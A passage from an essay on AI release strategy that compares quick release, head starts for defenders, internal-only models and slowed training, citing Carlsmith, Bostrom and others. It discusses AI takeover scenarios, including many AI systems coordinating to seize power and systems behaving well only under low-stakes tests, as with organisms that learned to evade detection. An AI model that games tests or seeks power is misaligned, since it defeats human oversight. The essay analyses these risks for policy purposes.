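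Experience in other kinds of engineering supports the argument. Patel suggested to Sutskever that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. AI companies have had similar experiences. OpenAI began giving developers access to its models in 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

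Early use need not be public, however. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. The company then paused access, built new tests from the failures and strengthened its safeguards. Such evidence is stronger support for starting with a small deployment that the company can stop than for starting with millions of customers.

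#### When the first failure is too large

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, survive it and can apply the lesson to the next system. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the case in which they don't survive. It considers the first time an AI has a “decisive strategic advantage”, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. The outcome then depends on whether the AI chooses to use this ability, and if it does, people can't learn from the mistake.

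Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The engineers behind the moon landing practised in similar situations where failure was less serious. The same method may not work for AI, because a system might behave well only when the stakes are low. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) cites an experiment with simulated organisms in which a researcher tried to remove any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped reproducing there, so the test no longer revealed the fast ones.

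Gradual release therefore fails if capability jumps from a level at which failures are survivable to one at which the first failure is catastrophic. Mowshowitz describes one such jump in capability, though not to a catastrophic level, in *Claude Mythos #3*. Anthropic uses an index to combine many test results into one measure of capability. Anthropic's models followed a very clear trend on this index until Mythos Preview, which scored above that trend. The jump did not cause a catastrophe, so an unexpected rise in test scores is not enough to make gradual release fail, but it was large enough for Anthropic to abandon its usual kind of release.

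Delaying releases can also make smooth development reach the public in sudden jumps. Suppose that the damage a new model could do rises tenfold each year, and that the worst failure so far cost $100 million. If companies release a new model every three months, the next one could do about 1.8 times as much damage as the last, or $180 million. If they wait two years, it could do 100 times as much, or $10 billion. Frequent releases give people more chances to learn from failures they can recover from, as long as the companies act on the warnings.

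Carlsmith wants the rest of the world to be strong enough that no single AI could take over, and releasing good AI systems widely helps with that. But if people come to rely on many AI systems to guard against one another, those systems might together be able to take over, either by coordinating or by seeking power separately at about the same time. Early release makes a takeover by a single AI less likely, but it can bring a takeover by many closer if AI systems come to run armies, security and the economy.

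### Four policies compared

The table compares each policy with a company that trains at full speed and releases each model a few months after finishing it.

| Policy | Theft of the weights | Misuse | Harmful action by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release quickly | Higher, because copies reach more servers sooner | Higher at first, though more defenders also get the model | Higher in customers' systems, but lower in AI research if outsiders notice flaws in time |
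| Give defenders a head start | Slightly higher, or much higher if partners hold copies | Lower, if defenders use the time to make repairs | Little change, unless a longer delay means more unsupervised research |
| Keep the best models internal | Lower, though the research cluster is still a target | Lower from the public, higher from insiders who want power | Higher, if the models build their own successors |
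| Slow training | Lower, because there is less to steal and more time to protect it | Lower, unless a less careful rival takes the lead | Lower, with the same exception |

Releasing quickly makes most sense for a hosted model that is only slightly more capable than the ones already on sale, because the added danger is small and the company can withdraw the model if it turns out to be worse than expected. Early release makes least sense when the weights are published, because nobody can recall them.

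Defenders are given a head start so that they can repair flaws before attackers get equally capable models. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes this as the explicit goal of Project Glasswing. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 flaws and repair half of the remaining ones each month. After one month 500 are left, and after three months 125. Each further month helps less, while everyone else still goes without the model. A head start is also much less useful against biological weapons, because defenders can't patch the human body the way they patch a browser.

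*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that a permanent head start for defenders might even be the best protection against misuse for some years. Companies would keep public models well behind internal ones so that defenders always had better tools. But this would be expensive and take discipline, and if a much stronger model did reach the public, people would be less ready for it. Somebody would also have to choose the defenders, and Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, object to a profit-making company making such decisions for a democratic society.

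SSI has considered the purest form of the third policy, building superintelligence without selling anything first. Sutskever told Patel that this would spare the company the "rat race" of the market and its difficult trade-offs. That is a real advantage, given how much commercial pressure the larger companies face. But Sutskever said he had come to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally, because even people who work on AI struggle to imagine more powerful systems until they see them. He also expected SSI to release its system gradually even if it built it in seclusion, though the first release would then still be a large jump.

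Of the four policies, only slowing training can reduce all three dangers at once, because it acts before the dangerous model exists. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that governments should decide which systems are too risky to develop at all, because someone could steal even an unreleased model, and should cooperate internationally so that competition doesn't defeat the rules. Lawfare discusses *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Kokotajlo and his colleagues for delaying superintelligence. Their group's case for early release is therefore compatible with slowing AI down, and the June essay acknowledges that a delayed release could be a useful first step towards that.

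The philosopher Nick Bostrom would put the delay later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that in many circumstances developers should reach human-level capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest at that point, when researchers have the actual system to study. His reason for hurrying until then is that people die while they wait for the medical advances a superintelligence could bring. If it would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once with a probability *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

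(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept a 97% risk when they could wait. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the risk today were 20%, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it brought the risk down to about 18%, since 0.975 × 0.82 ≈ 0.8. He also counts only the interests of people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer wait to reduce the risk of extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

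The usefulness of a pause before deployment also depends on good tests. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with an 80% risk would pass three such tests in a row less than 1% of the time, compared with 51% for a system with a 20% risk and 73% for one with a 10% risk. Tests like these can detect very risky systems but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

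Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If a company spent the pause using the finished system to build a more powerful one, it would create the main danger described in *Beware delaying public deployment*. To avoid this, the company would have to let researchers study the system without letting the system do AI research, and outsiders would need some way to check that it was following this rule.
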